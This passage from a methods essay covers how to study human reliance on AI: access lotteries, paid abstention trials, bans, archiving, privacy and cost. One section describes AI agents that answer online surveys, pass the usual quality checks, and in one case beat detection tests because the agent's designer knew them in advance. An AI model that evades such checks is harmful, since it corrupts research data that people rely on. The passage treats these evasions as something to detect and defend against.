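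### People who get AI later or give it up

A lottery creates the best comparison group, and it is easiest to justify when there are too few AI licences for everyone, because some people would have to go without anyway. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 66 large firms, which could each buy at most 300 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant at the time. The firms recruited at least twice as many workers as they had licences for the trial, and the licences were assigned by lottery. The firms agreed to keep to the result for six months.

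Where supply isn't limited, researchers can randomise the delay. Alibaba gave an AI system to 302 of 647 customer service workers in August 2024 and to the rest 17 days later, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Few people would object to that wait, but it is too short for much skill to fade. A longer delay is harder to justify. *Waiting for Help* (2026), a trial of psychological support for young Danish adults whose parents misused alcohol or drugs, is a good model. The researchers invited only people who already faced a wait of more than a year, so joining the control group didn't make anyone wait longer. An employer with a staggered rollout could likewise draw lots for the order, which wouldn't lengthen the average wait.

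Few workers will formally refuse to wait, but many will get AI somewhere else. Some of the control workers in the Copilot trial obtained licences anyway, and everyone could use ChatGPT. Meanwhile, 10% of the workers who won a licence never used it. Dillon and colleagues therefore compared the groups as the lottery had assigned them, and found that winners spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. For workers who became regular users because they won, they estimated a saving of 3.6 hours. The two figures imply that the lottery turned only about 36% of the winners into regular users:

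1.3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.36

A study of skill would face the same dilution, and would need a far larger sample than if everyone had kept to their group.

A baseline panel could also assign each member random AI-free days and test them on those days and on ordinary ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, staff watched the students while they worked, but this is hardly possible at home or in an office. METR's trouble recruiting programmers suggests that many people would refuse AI-free days. Some will have good reasons, such as a disability that makes writing hard without AI. Participants should be able to end an AI-free day whenever they need to without leaving the study, and researchers should record how often they end one early and why.

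Some people will stop using AI for longer if they are paid. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users at a rate of $40 a week to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day, so that the control group would also experience stopping. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which included messages from other devices.

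Of the 306 participants, 214 (70%) finished the study and complied fully. In the control group, 74% finished, compared with 86% of those who stopped for two weeks, perhaps because the control group had less money at stake. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with inverse-probability weights and got similar results.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met others in person more often. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Someone without AI may therefore be relying on another person, in which case a skill test after the two weeks would partly reflect what they learned from that person.

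The participants were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all the criteria, including willingness to stop for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would have wanted $400, and those people presumably rely on AI most. Offering more would recruit some of them, but a large payment can also push someone who is short of money into giving up a tool they need for their job.

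Researchers can also use differences in exposure to AI that they didn't create. They then don't have to ask anyone to give up AI and have much less to justify ethically, but the evidence is weaker. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that a national ban on ChatGPT cut novice programmers' productivity by 15.2%, and that it hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

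However, a legal ban doesn't guarantee that people stop using AI. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used the wording of scientific abstracts to estimate who had written them with ChatGPT, and found that use was generally higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. The method can't rule out that scientists used a different chatbot, but they were evidently using one. A comparison between places has to measure how much people in each place actually use AI.

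### Survey answers written by AI

Some participants in a study of reliance on AI may be AI agents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answered surveys coherently and passed the usual quality checks. Researchers have since argued about how often such agents take surveys in practice.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. At least one of the five flagged 2.4% of the in-person group, 6% of respondents on Prolific, a widely used recruitment platform, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample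 Providers* reports far fewer agents, with 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch a person who pastes in text or looks up answers, while the lower figures come from a tool that detects automated software. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* adds that Prolific built the tool and funded the study with the lower figures. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

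Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* that there is little evidence of AI agents joining survey panels and operating there unaided. They treat people who get help from a chatbot as a separate problem. This second problem is probably more common. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed participants in summer 2025 and found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of those on Prolific and over 80% of those on Mechanical Turk.

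Surveys that anyone can open from a public link are the most exposed to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Timed tasks may also be vulnerable. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, found reaction times that looked computer-generated in an online experiment, though the experiment had only 39 participants.

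Contamination is especially damaging when the subject is AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those that passed gave 1.04. Suppose the share of failing responses rose from 6% to 41% between two waves, while nobody's opinion changed:

First wave: 0.06 × 2.47 + 0.94 × 1.04 ≈ 1.13

Later wave: 0.41 × 2.47 + 0.59 × 1.04 ≈ 1.63

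The public would seem to have become much more accepting of AI.

Selecting survey participants at random by address is the best protection against fake respondents. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling, methods chief Courtney Kennedy explains that panel members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $11 per survey. A fraudster could make perhaps $22 a month, compared with thousands of dollars from fake accounts on sites that anyone can join. But random selection doesn't stop a genuine panel member from asking a chatbot for the answers.

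Asking people not to use AI may prevent much of its use. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they found no AI-written answers among 50 participants. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Questions with only one believable answer also help. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to an open online poll claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed at least one of four such questions cut the share who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%. Many of these respondents may just have been careless or dishonest people.

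Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that no single check caught every agent and that open-ended written answers distinguished agents from people best. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the checks regularly, because the only agent that passed all of theirs had a designer who knew them in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, more than the $1 reward, but such costs are falling fast. The checks therefore have to change between waves while the anchor questions stay the same. To keep the waves comparable, researchers can save the written answers and typing records from each one and later run a single detector over all of them. Having some people take the survey in person each time would show how often the checks wrongly flag a human as an agent.

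Researchers should mark suspicious responses rather than simply delete them all, publish results with and without them, and try to interview some of the respondents by phone. Someone who has a chatbot fill in a survey about chatbots probably relies on them a good deal, so removing these responses would make the sample look more independent than the population is.

### What to archive

A researcher in 2034 will need to know what participants saw. For every AI answer, the archive should contain the full exchange, the date, the exact model version, the system prompt and settings, and any web pages or tools the model used. The name "GPT-4o" is not enough, because OpenAI released several versions under it.

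The Talk2AI dataset shows why hidden instructions matter. Carrillo and colleagues published every conversation, and their paper reports the instructions they added to participants' messages without the participants seeing them. The model had to point out fallacies in a person's first argument, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. Someone who read only the conversations might conclude that chatbots in 2025 were curt and argumentative by default.

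Researchers should also ask participants in the first wave for permission to link their answers later to other records, such as chat histories, exam results or medical files, because many participants will be impossible to reach by 2034. It is best to ask separately about each kind of record, so that someone who wants to keep their medical file private can still share their exam results.

People who agree to have their records linked may not be typical. In Mercer's open online poll, 49% of respondents were willing to give their name and address so that Pew could look them up in voter records. Of these, 12% had said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign of insincere answers, compared with 3% of those who declined. A probability panel would probably do better, but this difference is a reason to report results for everyone as well as for the people with linked records.

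Finally, researchers should publish their definitions and the plans for their main analyses before they see the results. Someone who can choose in 2034 what counts as a "frequent user", or how to average the weight of advice, can often make the same data show either a rise or a fall in reliance. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see what changed. Zhao and colleagues planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but later used all the waves. They reported the change and checked that the original method gave similar estimates. Public registries also keep old versions of a plan. The American Economic Association's AEA RCT Registry (2026) shows that the team behind a trial of about 3,000 people on AI use in surveys added a follow-up survey to its plan in May.

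### Privacy and cost

An archive that lasts for decades puts the people in it at risk, and removing names protects them less every year. In its *Call for Comments* on its code of ethics, the American Association for Public Opinion Research warns that better tools for collecting and linking data make it easier to identify people even in de-identified records. A conversation about a rare illness, together with an age and a town, may be enough to identify someone. Hackers could also steal the archive, or a court could order its release, as one did with OpenAI's logs.

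This is a strong objection to keeping people's real conversations, but a much weaker one to the core of the design. Participants who judge an invented patient's headache with the help of a fixed advisor reveal very little about themselves, so researchers can keep those exchanges in full and publish most of them.

If researchers label real chat histories by topic and type as soon as they receive them and then delete the text, nobody can later apply a better definition or check whether a new classifier caused an apparent trend. A classifier change may have caused such a trend in Anthropic's figures on directive conversations. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text only for participants who explicitly agree, in a secure facility that researchers have to visit, and to keep only the labels for everyone else. Participants should be able to withdraw their text at any time, even though that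 leaves gaps in the data.

The money goes mostly to people rather than storage. If everyone in the abstention trial had finished and complied, Zhao and colleagues would have paid participants about $40,000. Supervised tests and random samples of addresses cost more per person, because they need staff, letters and repeated reminders. Cheap samples can still cost more in the end. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that platforms with their own panels charged more per response than marketplaces that resell access to many panels, but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

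A team that can't afford the whole design should reduce the sample size before cutting anything from the archive. Testing 1,000 people instead of 2,000 widens the margin of error on a figure of 60% from about 2.1 percentage points to 3.0. Saving the system prompt costs almost nothing, and without it nobody in 2034 can be sure what advice the participants were following.
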